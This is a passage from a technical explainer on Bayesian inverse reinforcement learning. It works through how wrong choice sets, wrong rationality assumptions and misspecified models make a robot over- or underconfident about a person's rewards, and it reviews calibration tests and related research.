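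Assuming too many alternatives also has a different worst case from assuming too few. Suppose that on the three-route map a person with A's weights can take only S or M, and takes M. M is the best of the three routes only under B, so a robot that assumes all three were available gives B a probability of 1. It gives A, the true hypothesis, a probability of 0, which no later demonstration can raise. A robot that assumes M was the only possible route learns nothing, because every hypothesis fits, and its entropy stays at 2 bits.

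Jonnavittula and Losey prefer the second outcome, because the robot's entropy still shows that it is uncertain. Under their assumptions, a robot that assumes too few alternatives also never rules out the true reward weights, because a path that is the best of everything the person could do is also the best in any smaller set that contains it.

### What the proof needs

The proof also needs a uniform prior, which Jonnavittula and Losey don't list among their assumptions. Suppose the robot gives C a prior of 0.94 and the other three hypotheses 0.02 each, for an entropy of 0.42 bits. The person can take only M and does so. A robot that knows this keeps its prior. A robot that wrongly assumes S was also available eliminates C and D, leaving A and B at 1/2 each and an entropy of 1 bit, so it is less confident than the gold standard.

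Perfect choice is the more important assumption. The proof starts from the fact that extra alternatives enlarge the denominator of the Boltzmann formula and so lower the demonstration's likelihood under every hypothesis. This is true at any β, but it doesn't determine the entropy, because Bayes' rule normalizes the posterior and only the ratios between likelihoods matter. When every likelihood is 0 or 1, an extra alternative can change these ratios only by eliminating a hypothesis. At a finite β, it can lower one likelihood by three quarters and barely affect another.

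The size of the effect follows from the Boltzmann formula. If the robot leaves route x out of the choice set C, the likelihood of a demonstration d becomes

$$P(d \mid \theta, C \setminus x) = \frac{P(d \mid \theta, C)}{1 - P(x \mid \theta, C)}.$$

Leaving out a route therefore favours the hypotheses under which the person would often have taken it. The entropy tends to fall if those hypotheses were already the most probable, or if they become much more probable than the rest. It rises if they were less probable than the others and become about equally probable.

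### Both signs on one map

The three-route map shows that considering fewer alternatives doesn't always make a robot less uncertain, so it can't be a general explanation for overconfidence like that in Freedman and colleagues' experiment. The table gives the robot's entropy after one walk along M, starting from equal priors.

| Routes the robot assumes | Entropy, β = 1 (bits) | Entropy, perfect choice (bits) | Most probable hypothesis, β = 1 |
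|---|---|---|---|
| M only | 2.00 | 2.00 | none |
| M and L | 1.87 | 1.58 | D |
| S and M | 1.67 | 1.00 | A |
| S, M and L | 1.79 | 0.00 | B |

With perfect choice, every added route lowers the entropy, consistent with the proof. But with β = 1, the entropy falls when the robot adds S to a set that contains only M, then rises when it adds L.

In the A1 example on this map, a person with B's weights took M when all three routes were open, and the robot omitted L from the alternatives it assumed. The robot was overconfident by 0.13 bits and gave the highest probability to A instead of B. A person with A's weights would take L 72% of the time, so omitting L multiplies A's likelihood by 3.6. It multiplies B's by only 1.3 and hardly changes those of C and D.

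If the robot assumes perfect choice instead, the same omission raises its entropy from 0 to 1 bit, because A becomes possible again alongside B. With the walk, the weights and the missing route unchanged, the sign of ΔH switches when the robot's β is about 1.5.

Omitting a route can also make the robot underconfident at β = 1. Suppose a person with A's weights takes L, and the robot omits M. A person with B's weights would take M 58% of the time, so omitting M raises the likelihood of L by the largest factor under B. B's posterior probability rises from 0.22 to 0.33, while A's falls from 0.76 to 0.65. Because the two are now closer together, the entropy rises from 0.89 to 1.02 bits, and ΔH is −0.13.

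The number of alternatives therefore doesn't determine whether the robot is overconfident. The table's two middle rows have the same number of routes, but one robot concludes that the person probably hates lava, while the other concludes that they may well enjoy it.

### Simulations and a study with a robot arm

To apply their advice, Jonnavittula and Losey needed a way to decide which alternatives to include. People choose demonstrations to teach a task, so they rarely show their worst options, and a robot can't count on seeing everything they can do. If someone can either tilt a mug or turn it over, and β is 5 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, the chance that they turn it over at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

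Their algorithm instead builds a choice set from the demonstrations themselves, plus variations the person could probably have produced with no more skill. Some variations add small random errors to a demonstrated path. Others are similar paths that require fewer joystick commands, or whose commands change less often. The robot then applies the usual Boltzmann formula to this set.

The variations usually do the task worse than the demonstration. If a person spills some coffee and the variations spill more, the robot infers that the person was trying not to spill. This lets it aim for a better result than any it has seen. The method therefore depends on the alternatives being worse as well as few.

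Jonnavittula and Losey tested the algorithm on simulated people with a range of β values, in four environments where something prevented the person from showing the best behaviour:

- In Lavaworld, the person steers a point towards a goal and wants to avoid lava, but can see only a short distance around the point.
- In Cartpole, they balance a pole on a moving cart, with a limit on how often they can change their input.
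- In Lander, they land a spacecraft on the moon under a similar limit.
- In Swarm, they guide three race cars through an obstacle course but can control only one car at a time.

The researchers listed a finite number of possible rewards for each environment so they could compute the entropy exactly. They compared their new algorithm with a robot that knew the true choice set, a standard Bayesian robot that assumed the person could do anything, and a robot that considered only random variations of the demonstrations. The standard robot was overconfident, while the two robots with small choice sets were underconfident. The new algorithm gave the true reward more probability than the standard robot did. The simulated people made mistakes, so the direction the proof predicts can hold even when people don't choose perfectly.

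Ten students then taught a robot arm with seven joints, using a joystick with only two axes. They gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks, and each task had something that made it hard to do well. To drop rubbish in a bin, the arm had to rotate around an obstruction, but the students could control only the position of its hand. The researchers added random noise to the arm's motion while the students stacked a marker. When the students carried coffee, moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup.

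The standard robot learned to copy the flawed demonstrations. The new algorithm estimated the reward weights more accurately and had lower regret, which here means the reward lost compared with the best possible path. The students also preferred it, with statistically significant differences in their ratings.

This is good evidence that assuming unlimited ability harms people whose ability is limited. However, every task prevented the students from showing what they wanted, so the study couldn't measure how much the algorithm would disadvantage someone without such limits. It also measured accuracy and regret, not confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that the programmer has to tune the rules that generate the variations, and that the right settings may differ between environments.

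Later work keeps the idea that a robot can do better than its teacher. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers an expert who can take only some of the robot's actions in each state, and separates learning the reward from copying the expert's actions. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) learns a policy without a reward function. It considers actions that an imperfect person might have intended but did not show, and looks for a policy that explains all the demonstrations consistently.

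### How repetition sharpens the error

A wrong choice set may affect the robot's plan after several demonstrations even if it doesn't after one. Suppose a person with B's weights, who never errs and could take any of the three routes, walks along M every time. The table compares a robot that omits L from the choice set with one that includes all three routes. Both use β = 1.

| Walks along M | Omits L: probability of A | Omits L: entropy (bits) | Omits L: planned route | Knows all routes: entropy (bits) | ΔH (bits) |
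|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.67 | M | 1.79 | +0.13 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 1.25 | L | 1.33 | +0.08 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 1.01 | L | 0.86 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.76 | L | 0.29 | −0.47 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.35 | L | 0.01 | −0.34 |

After one walk, the mistaken robot still plans to take M, so its regret is zero. From the second walk on, it takes L and loses 1 point. By the tenth walk, it gives A a probability of 0.93, and its entropy is only 0.35 bits. A programmer who saw such low entropy would probably conclude that the robot had learned what the person wanted.

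This outcome also contradicts the worst case that Jonnavittula and Losey derived for perfect choice, in which a robot that assumes too few alternatives learns nothing. With β = 1, such a robot can become almost certain of the wrong reward.

The sign of ΔH changes at the third walk. The robot that knows all three routes becomes certain faster, because each walk along M multiplies its odds of B against A by 2.2, while the mistaken robot's odds of A against B are multiplied by only 1.3. After ten walks the mistaken robot therefore counts as underconfident, as the B3 robot did after 20.

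Swapping the true and assumed choice sets reverses all the signs. Suppose a person with A's weights can take only S and M, but the robot assumes L is also available. The robot is underconfident after one or two walks along M and overconfident from the third walk on. The next table gives the outcomes after ten walks for both people.

| The person | The robot assumes | Most probable hypothesis | Entropy (bits) | Planned route | Regret |
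|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's weights, all routes open | S, M and L | B, 0.999 | 0.01 | M | 0 |
| B's weights, all routes open | S and M | A, 0.93 | 0.35 | L | 1 |
| A's weights, L closed | S and M | A, 0.93 | 0.35 | L | 0 |
| A's weights, L closed | S, M and L | B, 0.999 | 0.01 | M | 1 |

Each mistake loses 1 point on this map, so neither is safer. The robot sees the same ten walks in all four cases, so it can't infer from the demonstrations whether L was open. But the robot that assumes too many routes is more certain of its wrong answer, as Jonnavittula and Losey would expect.

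### Whether the two results can be reconciled

These calculations suggest how both groups could be right. Freedman and colleagues gave each robot one demonstration from a person who chose perfectly, but the robot used a Boltzmann likelihood. Jonnavittula and Losey proved their result for a robot that also assumes perfect choice, and their human participants demonstrated each task several times. On the three-route map, when β is low and the robot has seen only one or two walks, the sign of ΔH after a walk along M matches Freedman and colleagues' result. With a higher β or more walks along M, the sign matches Jonnavittula and Losey's prediction.

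This explanation is possible but not established. Freedman and colleagues don't report β, so nobody can check which side of the switch their robots were on. They also drew their choice sets at random, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey compared realistic limits on a person's control with the assumption that the person could do anything. This difference matters because, under the formula for omitting a route, the effect depends on which hypotheses predict the missing route. An experiment that separately varied β, the number of demonstrations and the method of drawing the sets could settle the question.

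The advice is harder to reconcile because the alternatives a robot should assume depend on the person. If someone couldn't choose their best option, the robot shouldn't infer that they didn't want it. But when someone considered every option and chose a moderate one, the robot should infer that they preferred it to the others. If it compares their choice only with what a less skilled version of that person would do, it will overestimate the strength of their preferences. The robot that omitted L made this mistake when it attributed A's strong dislike of lava to B, whose dislike was mild.

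### When leaving options out does no harm

Economists have a similar problem when they infer preferences from purchases without knowing which products a shopper considered. They also use the Boltzmann rule, which they call "logit". Griffith, Crawford and Iaria, in *Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity using Sufficient Sets*, build a smaller set from the products a consumer has been observed choosing. If this set lies inside the true choice set, they call it sufficient and use it to estimate preferences without knowing what else the consumer considered.

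The three-route map shows why this can work. Suppose all the routes are open and a person with B's weights follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The robot discards every walk along L and treats the remaining walks as choices between S and M. About 73% of those follow M, the same share that B predicts for a choice between the two. With enough walks, the robot will identify B even though its choice set omits L.

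The method fails if the set of alternatives depends on the person's choice in the wrong way. Suppose the robot compares each walk only with the next shorter route, so it compares M with S, and L with M. It learns nothing from a walk along S, because there is no shorter route. Every alternative it assumes was really available. But with B true and β = 1, each walk multiplies the odds of A against B by an average of 1.44, and the robot ends up certain of A. The shorter routes have more lava, so every comparison suggests that the person was avoiding lava.

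In *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, the economists Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022) report a related error in their earlier survey. The survey gave the wrong condition for a sufficient set, which has to be symmetric among its elements. A robot that compares demonstrations only with simpler alternatives makes a clearly asymmetric comparison of this kind.

Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm reduces the problem by putting all the demonstrations and their variations into one set, which it uses for every demonstration. If a person takes L even once, the algorithm adds L to the set. But a careful person who prefers M will never take L, so the robot will keep leaving L out of the set.

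### Where the posterior settles under a false model

The robot that became certain of A illustrates a general result. Let q(d) be the probability that the person really gives demonstration d, and let p_θ(d) be the probability that the robot's model assigns to it under hypothesis θ. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which earlier compared a posterior with its prior, can also compare these two distributions:

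$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_d q(d) \log_2 \frac{q(d)}{p_\theta(d)}.$$

A hypothesis's divergence measures how badly it predicts the person's behaviour, and is zero only if the predictions are exactly right. Each demonstration changes the log odds between two hypotheses, on average, by the difference between their divergences. Over many demonstrations these changes add up, and the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, whether or not it is true.

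For the person who always takes M, the divergence is −log₂ of the probability that the hypothesis gives to M. When the robot assumes only S and M, the divergence is 0.07 bits for A, 0.45 for B, 1.89 for C and 3.07 for D. The true hypothesis, B, gives M a probability of 73%, while A gives it 95%. Each walk therefore moves the log odds 0.38 bits towards A, which is the factor of 1.3 found above. The entropy falls towards zero because A predicts the walks better than the other hypotheses do, and this would happen even if A predicted them poorly.

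Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when none of the hypotheses is true, the posterior still ends up confined, under certain conditions, to a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, the prior and the real source of the data. The set can contain more than one hypothesis, and the posterior need not converge within it.

This can make the robot repeatedly become confident and then change its mind. Suppose the robot's list contains only A and C, but the person has B's weights and follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. All three routes are open, and the robot knows it. Walks along M don't affect the odds, because M is equally likely under A and C. Each walk along S multiplies the odds of C by 55, and each walk along L divides them by 55. The person takes S and L equally often, so the two hypotheses have the same divergence.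 Whenever the robot has seen one more S than L, it gives C a probability of 0.98, and its entropy is 0.13 bits. Whenever it has seen one more L than S, it is just as confident of A. The more probable hypothesis will keep switching between A and C, however many walks the robot sees.

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the theory to models with infinitely many parameters and derives how fast the posterior concentrates around the hypothesis with the smallest divergence. The results assume that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. The prior also has to put enough probability near the closest hypothesis, and the model can't be too complex. A short list of hypotheses with positive priors meets the last two conditions.

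*On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples of more complicated models in which the usual condition on the prior does not guarantee that the posterior concentrates. It also includes a preliminary extension to observations that are independent but come from different distributions. This is closer to the situation of a robot that sees demonstrations from several start cells, since the available routes differ from cell to cell.

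A false model doesn't always lead to a false conclusion. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian fitting a curve to noisy data can recover the right curve even when wrongly assuming that the noise is Gaussian. Similarly, on the three-route map, if the robot assumes all three routes and β = 1 but the person never errs, the robot still infers B from ten walks along M.

The same wrong β gives a wrong answer for a different person. Someone with C's weights who never errs will take S every time. Hypothesis D predicts S more often than C does, so after 20 walks the robot gives D a probability of 0.98. The robot is nearly certain that the person enjoys lava, when they are indifferent to it. It knew the choice set and had the true hypothesis on its list, so its only mistake was to expect errors the person never made, which does no harm on this map.

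### When the learner's own actions shape its data

The demonstrations considered so far did not depend on what the robot did. A robot that chooses its own queries affects the data it sees, and this can change which hypothesis has the smallest divergence. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), the posterior then concentrates on hypotheses whose divergence is close to the minimum for the mix of actions the learner has taken up to that point. If the mix keeps changing, the hypotheses that the posterior favours can keep changing too.

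Suppose the robot wrongly thinks that the person can't steer along L but can judge a recording of it. Some of its queries ask for a demonstration, which it interprets as a choice between S and M. The others are comparisons, which ask the person to choose between recordings of M and L. The person has B's weights, never errs, and answers M every time, while the robot uses β = 1. If fewer than 21% of the queries are comparisons, the robot becomes certain of A. Between 21% and 79%, it correctly becomes certain of B. Above 79%, it settles on C, or on D if nearly all the queries are comparisons.

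In that example the robot follows a fixed mix of queries. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyses a learner whose actions depend on its current belief. The learner repeatedly picks one of two actions and observes a payoff. It has two models of the payoffs, and both may be wrong. It uses Thompson sampling, so each time it draws a model at random from its posterior and takes the action that is best under that model.

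If both models recommend the same action, the learner always takes it, and the posterior goes to whichever model better predicts that action's payoffs. If the models disagree, there are three possible patterns:

- **Self-confirming.** Each model predicts the results of its own recommended action better than the other model does. The learner eventually becomes certain of one of them, and early luck determines which.
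- **Uniform dominance.** One model predicts better whichever action the learner takes, so the learner always ends up certain of that model.
- **Self-defeating.** Each model's recommended action produces results that favour the other model. The posterior never settles, however much data the learner collects.

Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a firm that is learning how much it can sell at different prices. The firm is wrong about how strongly customers react to price, and it is choosing between a high and a low estimate of overall demand. If it overestimates their reaction, it eventually settles on one price, possibly the wrong one. If it underestimates their reaction, it may switch between two prices forever. At the high price it sells less than it expected under either estimate, which favours the low estimate, so it lowers the price. It then sells more than it expected under either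 estimate, which favours the high estimate, so it raises the price again.

The self-confirming pattern is the most dangerous for anyone who relies on entropy, because the posterior's entropy goes to zero whether the learner has settled on the better action or the worse one. If it has settled on the worse one, it loses reward in every later round. Uniform dominance doesn't prevent this, because the model that predicts better may still lead to the worse action. In the self-defeating pattern, the learner also keeps losing reward because it keeps taking the worse action some of the time, but its changing posterior at least signals that something is wrong.

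Dai and colleagues find that with more than two models, it becomes harder for all of them to remain plausible. If the models' errors are roughly symmetric, the posterior over a large class should usually concentrate on one model or a few. Their learner observes its own payoffs instead of a person's demonstrations, so the results apply to active IRL only by analogy. But like their learner, a robot that picks queries by expected information gain uses its current belief to determine what evidence it will see next.

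## How to test whether a sharp posterior deserves trust

A robot can become almost certain of the wrong reward for three reasons. The program may approximate the posterior badly and produce a narrower distribution than Bayes' rule would give. The model of the person may be false, for example because the robot assumes the wrong choice set. Or the list of hypotheses may not include the true reward. The entropy can be equally low in all three cases, so a programmer needs other tests.

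The programmer can detect a bad approximation by testing the robot on simulated people whose rewards are known. If the simulation relies on the robot's own assumptions, however, the test will miss a false model of how people act or a true reward missing from those the robot considers. To find those errors, the programmer has to compare the robot's beliefs with what real people do.

### Calibration and coverage

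A robot is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that hypotheses it gives a probability of 0.7 are true 70% of the time. Coverage is the share of cases in which a credible set contains the truth, and it should be about 90% for 90% sets.

We can run this test on the three-route map by simulating many people. Each gets the weights of A, B, C or D with equal probability and takes one Boltzmann-rational walk with β = 1. The robot then reports its 90% set for each person, and the set contains the true hypothesis for 96% of them. The figure is above 90% because the probabilities of only four hypotheses rarely add up to exactly 90%, so the set usually holds more.

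An exact posterior always passes this test on average if the simulation draws people from the prior and they behave according to the model. Coverage can still be lower for one kind of person. It is 88% for people with D's weights, because the robot's set leaves out D whenever they take M or L.

A bad approximation would fail this test. For example, if the robot put all its probability on the most likely hypothesis, each set would contain just that hypothesis, and only 54% of the sets would contain the true one.

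Good coverage isn't enough, because a robot that ignored every demonstration and kept its prior would also be calibrated. A second measure, the average log probability that the robot gives to the truth, penalises both vagueness and false confidence.

### A calibration test on 100 gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues ran both tests on two variational methods, QVIRL and AVRIL. QVIRL is their own method and fits a Gaussian to the Q-values. AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021, is faster. As the reference, they used ValueWalk, which samples from the true posterior.

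The experiment used 100 random grids of 8 by 8 cells, with each cell's reward drawn from a Gaussian with a mean of −1 and a spread of 3. The demonstrator followed the Boltzmann rule with β = 2 and gave five demonstrations of at most five steps each, so the robot saw no more than 25 of the 64 cells. Returns in the table are scaled so that 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the return of the best policy under the true reward.

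| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells whose true reward lies in the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities in the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Return of the best plan for the average reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| Return of the risk-averse plan | 75.8 | 66.9 | 36.7 |

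QVIRL's intervals were as reliable as those of the sampled posterior, while AVRIL's missed the true reward in almost half the cells. The log densities also show that no method could learn much from so few steps. If the spread of 3 is a standard deviation, the prior alone, without the demonstrations, would score about −2.52 per cell, which is barely worse than ValueWalk and QVIRL and far better than AVRIL.

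ValueWalk's coverage was slightly below 90%, by three standard errors, possibly because the program that generated the grids ended episodes in the highest-reward cells, while the prior treated all cells alike. Even a posterior that is calibrated for each cell can misjudge the value of a whole plan. ValueWalk's plan was worth 112 on the table's scale when averaged over its posterior, but only 75 under the true rewards. The same flaw in the prior may have contributed to this gap, and so may the scale, which depends on each grid's true rewards.

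### Why AVRIL's posterior is too narrow

The cause is that AVRIL estimates only one set of Q-values. Many sets fit the same demonstrations, and each implies different rewards, but the spread of AVRIL's posterior covers only rewards that are consistent with the one set it estimated.

The width of AVRIL's posterior depends heavily on λ, a setting that determines how tightly the method ties rewards to Q-values. On a 3-by-3 grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that with λ at 0.2, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine cells, where the sampled posterior had standard deviations between 40 and 64. Shrinking a standard deviation from 40 to 0.2 lowers a Gaussian's entropy by 7.6 bits, and no evidence justified that drop. With λ at 0.5, the standard deviation fell below 0.001 in eight cells. With λ at 0.1, the posterior was essentially the prior. Chan and van der Schaar gave no guidance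 on choosing λ, and a user could get very different entropies from the same demonstrations by changing it.

In the main test, Bajgar and colleagues chose the λ that brought AVRIL closest to ValueWalk on ten other grids, so the table shows AVRIL under favourable conditions. AVRIL's plan for the average reward still did worse than random moves. The narrow posterior can't be the only cause, because its averages were also too close to the prior's. The risk-averse plan, which maximises the average return over the worst 10% of the posterior, did better but earned only about half as much as ValueWalk's.

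The false confidence also hurt AVRIL's choice of queries. Each method could request up to 30 demonstrations, picking the start cells by expected information gain. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, but AVRIL stopped improving after 10 queries. Bajgar and colleagues think AVRIL's uncertainty didn't change enough in response to new demonstrations to guide the next query.

### Why simulated people can't expose a false model

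In all these grids, the simulated demonstrator followed the Boltzmann rule, the robot used the correct β, and the true rewards came from the robot's prior. The results therefore show how well each program approximates the posterior, but not whether the posterior would be right about a person's rewards.

The three-route map shows how such a test can mislead. Suppose the robot assumes β = 4, but real people have β = 1. Its 90% sets contain the truth 98% of the time when the programmer tests it on simulated people with β = 4, but 72% of the time with real people. The robot treats every walk as a careful choice, so it rules out hypotheses that are often true of careless people.

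Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL with a wrong β in a separate experiment. They tried every combination of four values for the demonstrator's β and the robot's, ranging from random to optimal behaviour, and measured how much probability the robot gave to the best action. With few demonstrations, the robot did best when it assumed a less reliable demonstrator than the real one. With more demonstrations, the right β mattered more. Overall, assuming slightly too low a β did less harm than assuming too high a one. But this experiment measured predictions of actions and didn't repeat the coverage test.

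### Inferring β together with the weights

A robot with a fixed β cannot conclude that none of its hypotheses fits, because Bayes' rule only compares them with each other.

Suppose S and L are shaded on the three-route map, M is in full sun, and the person cares only about shade. They take five walks along S and five along L. A robot that doesn't know about shade and assumes β = 1 gives B a probability of 0.999, and its posterior has an entropy of 0.01 bits. It is nearly certain that the person prefers M, the one route they never took. Ten walks along M would produce the same posterior, because one walk along S and one along L cross two lava cells in total, as do two walks along M, and the extra steps count equally under all four hypotheses.

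Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose that the robot infer β along with the weights and use it to measure how well its hypotheses explain the person's behaviour. If the behaviour looks random even under the best hypothesis, the probability shifts to low values of β. At β = 0, the demonstration leaves the prior over the weights unchanged.

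In the next table, the robot starts with equal probabilities for β = 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.

| Ten walks | B, with β fixed at 1 | Entropy (bits) | B, with β inferred | Entropy (bits) | Most probable β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All along M | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 2 (probability 0.95) |
| Five along S, five along L | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 2.00 | 0 (probability 0.96) |

The entropies describe the belief about the weights. Inferring β does not change the first result, but it turns the second from near certainty into an almost flat belief. As before, this works only if the scale of the rewards is fixed. Here the step weight of −1 fixes it, while Bobu and colleagues give every weight vector a length of 1.

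If the most probable β is below a threshold under every hypothesis, a robot can stop and ask for clarification, discard the demonstration, or keep planning with the flat belief.

### Four tests with a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward model used three features: motion efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers told the participants what to aim for and therefore knew whether the robot's hypotheses included the true reward.

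In the first test, the participants kept the cup away from the laptop, except in two of the 12 demonstrations, which came too close. Each of the other ten, used alone, led the robot to the right weights with a high β. When the robot used all 12 together, it still found the right weights, but the most probable β was about 1, compared with about 100 for one of the ten good demonstrations alone.

In the second test, the participants kept the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. The posterior was nearly flat over the weights, with most of the probability on the lowest values of β. Using all 12 demonstrations moved even more probability to those values. This concentration on low β is a warning sign that can't appear when β is fixed.

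The third test had the same aim but a different starting position, and the warning sometimes failed. Some participants happened to keep the cup far from the laptop as well as from themselves, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they wanted to protect the laptop. Others took the shortest path that avoided their bodies, which left the robot's belief flat. With all 12 demonstrations, β was low again, although the laptop hypothesis still stood out slightly.

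In the fourth test, the robot had the right feature, but people found it hard to demonstrate. They had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table at every point of the path, so the best path dropped straight down and stayed just above the table. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration left the robot unsure, but all 12 together led it to the right weights with a fairly high β.

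Low confidence can mean a missing reward or a clumsy demonstration, and more demonstrations help distinguish the two causes only if they are varied. Twelve paths that all avoided both the person and the laptop would have made the robot more confident in the wrong hypothesis. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow as robots consider more features, because a longer list is more likely to contain one that fits by accident.

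In another test, 12 people pushed the robot arm to correct it during a task. The robot estimated β by comparing each push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. When people corrected something outside the robot's hypotheses, such as the angle of the cup, the robot that estimated β had significantly less regret than one with a fixed β. When the hypotheses included the feature, the two did equally well. Estimating β reduced the harm from a missing feature but didn't add that feature to the robot's hypotheses.

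Inferring β doesn't catch every false model. In the earlier example, a person with B's weights always takes M, and the robot wrongly leaves L out of the choice set. If the robot also infers β, then after ten walks it assigns a probability of 0.84 to A and 0.93 to β being 1 or 2. The walks give no evidence of the error, because A predicts them almost perfectly.

### Predicting demonstrations the robot hasn't seen

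The programmer can also hold out some demonstrations and check how much probability the robot assigns to them. Trinh and colleagues tested only whether the robot's policy reproduced the held-out demonstrations, whereas a probability score also penalises false confidence.

The robot's posterior for the shade-lover on the three-route map fails this test. Under B, routes S and L each have a probability of 0.21, so the robot's average surprise is 2.24 bits per walk. Guessing uniformly among the three routes would give 1.58 bits. For a person who always takes M, the average is 0.80 bits. The posterior's entropy is 0.01 bits in both cases, but the robot predicts the shade-lover's routes less well than uniform guessing would.

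Bajgar and colleagues report held-out scores for two Atari games, which show that a method can play well yet predict the demonstrator's actions poorly. In Pong, IQ-Learn, which learns Q-values without measuring uncertainty, averaged 20.0 points, against QVIRL's 19.7. But the average log probability of the demonstrator's held-out actions was −12.4 for IQ-Learn and −2.1 for QVIRL. If these are averages per action, even QVIRL did slightly worse than a uniform guess among Pong's six actions, which would score −1.8. A held-out score needs such a baseline because a method can beat another and still predict no better than chance.

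Demonstrations from other maps are a much stronger test than held-out demonstrations from the same map, which can miss a serious mistake. The earlier robot assumed that the person could take M or L, when a person with A's weights could take only S or M. After 20 walks along M, it predicts the next one with a probability of 0.97, even though it has inferred that the person probably enjoys lava. On a new map with two equally long routes, one of which crosses three lava cells, the robot gives the lava-free route a probability of only 0.21, but the person takes that route practically every time.

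The strongest evidence against a model is a choice that has zero probability under it. A path outside the assumed choice set is one example. Another is a walk along M and then one along L, if the robot assumes perfect choice. The Boltzmann rule gives every path in the choice set some probability, so a robot that uses it can still compute a posterior after both walks. But contradictions then appear only as low probabilities, which the programmer has to look for.

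A very general reward function weakens all these tests. The result of Cao and colleagues implies that if every action in every cell has its own reward, some reward function reproduces any behaviour in which each action has a positive probability. The robot's predictions on that map will then become accurate even if its model of the person is false. A short list of features is more likely to leave out what the person wants, but the failure is easier to notice.

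### What behaviour alone can't settle

Even perfect predictions wouldn't prove that the robot has the right reward. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) suppose that the robot knows what the person would do in every state and must split this behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the person's reward into actions. They show that every reward function fits, because for any reward and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

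Someone who always takes L on the three-route map may have A's weights and choose perfectly. They may instead have the opposite weights, +4 for lava and +1 for steps, and always choose the worst route by those weights. Or they may want nothing and take L out of habit. The first two explanations also fit noisy behaviour equally well, because reversing the signs of both the weights and β leaves every Boltzmann probability unchanged. A robot that infers β avoids the reversed explanation only because its programmer excluded negative values of β.

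Preferring simpler explanations does not single out the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes only a short extra instruction, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one. The explanation in which the person wants nothing is among the simplest, because it needs only a description of the behaviour. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

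Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex, because it has to specify human biases in detail. They give arguments for this but not a proof. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include such facts.

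Observing the person on more maps often reduces the other ambiguities in IRL, but it may not reduce the ambiguity between planner and reward, because a person can plan badly in the same way on every map. If the robot assumes nothing about the planner, then for any policy it follows, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply them.

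The assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones rules out a person who always picks the worst route. Ordinary biases are harder to rule out. Someone may take route L because they dislike lava or because they misjudge the route's length, and both explanations are plausible.

### How close the model has to be

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that psychology and machine learning can make models of people more accurate but will never remove every error. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

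Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study this question mathematically. They call a model robust to a specified alternative rule if the inferred reward stays within a chosen distance of the true one when the person follows that rule instead. The distance ignores differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping and scale. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in reverse order. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

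This is less reassuring than Hong and colleagues' finding that, under certain conditions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure the ordinary distance between reward parameters. Lava weights of −0.01 and +0.01 are close by that measure but describe people with opposite preferences. Hong and colleagues also assume that one reward function fits the data best, which is often false in IRL. Many of their results need a further condition that may not hold in typical cases.

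A wrong reward can still lead to a good plan. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) as showing that a robot assuming Boltzmann rationality eventually finds the right optimal policies if the person takes optimal actions most often. For example, when the perfectly careful person has C's weights, the robot wrongly becomes almost certain of D but still takes S. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly claims that a wrong β adds an error to its guarantees in proportion to how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour. These results give more reason to trust the robot's competence than its conclusions about what the person values.

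### Learning from people whose rewards are known

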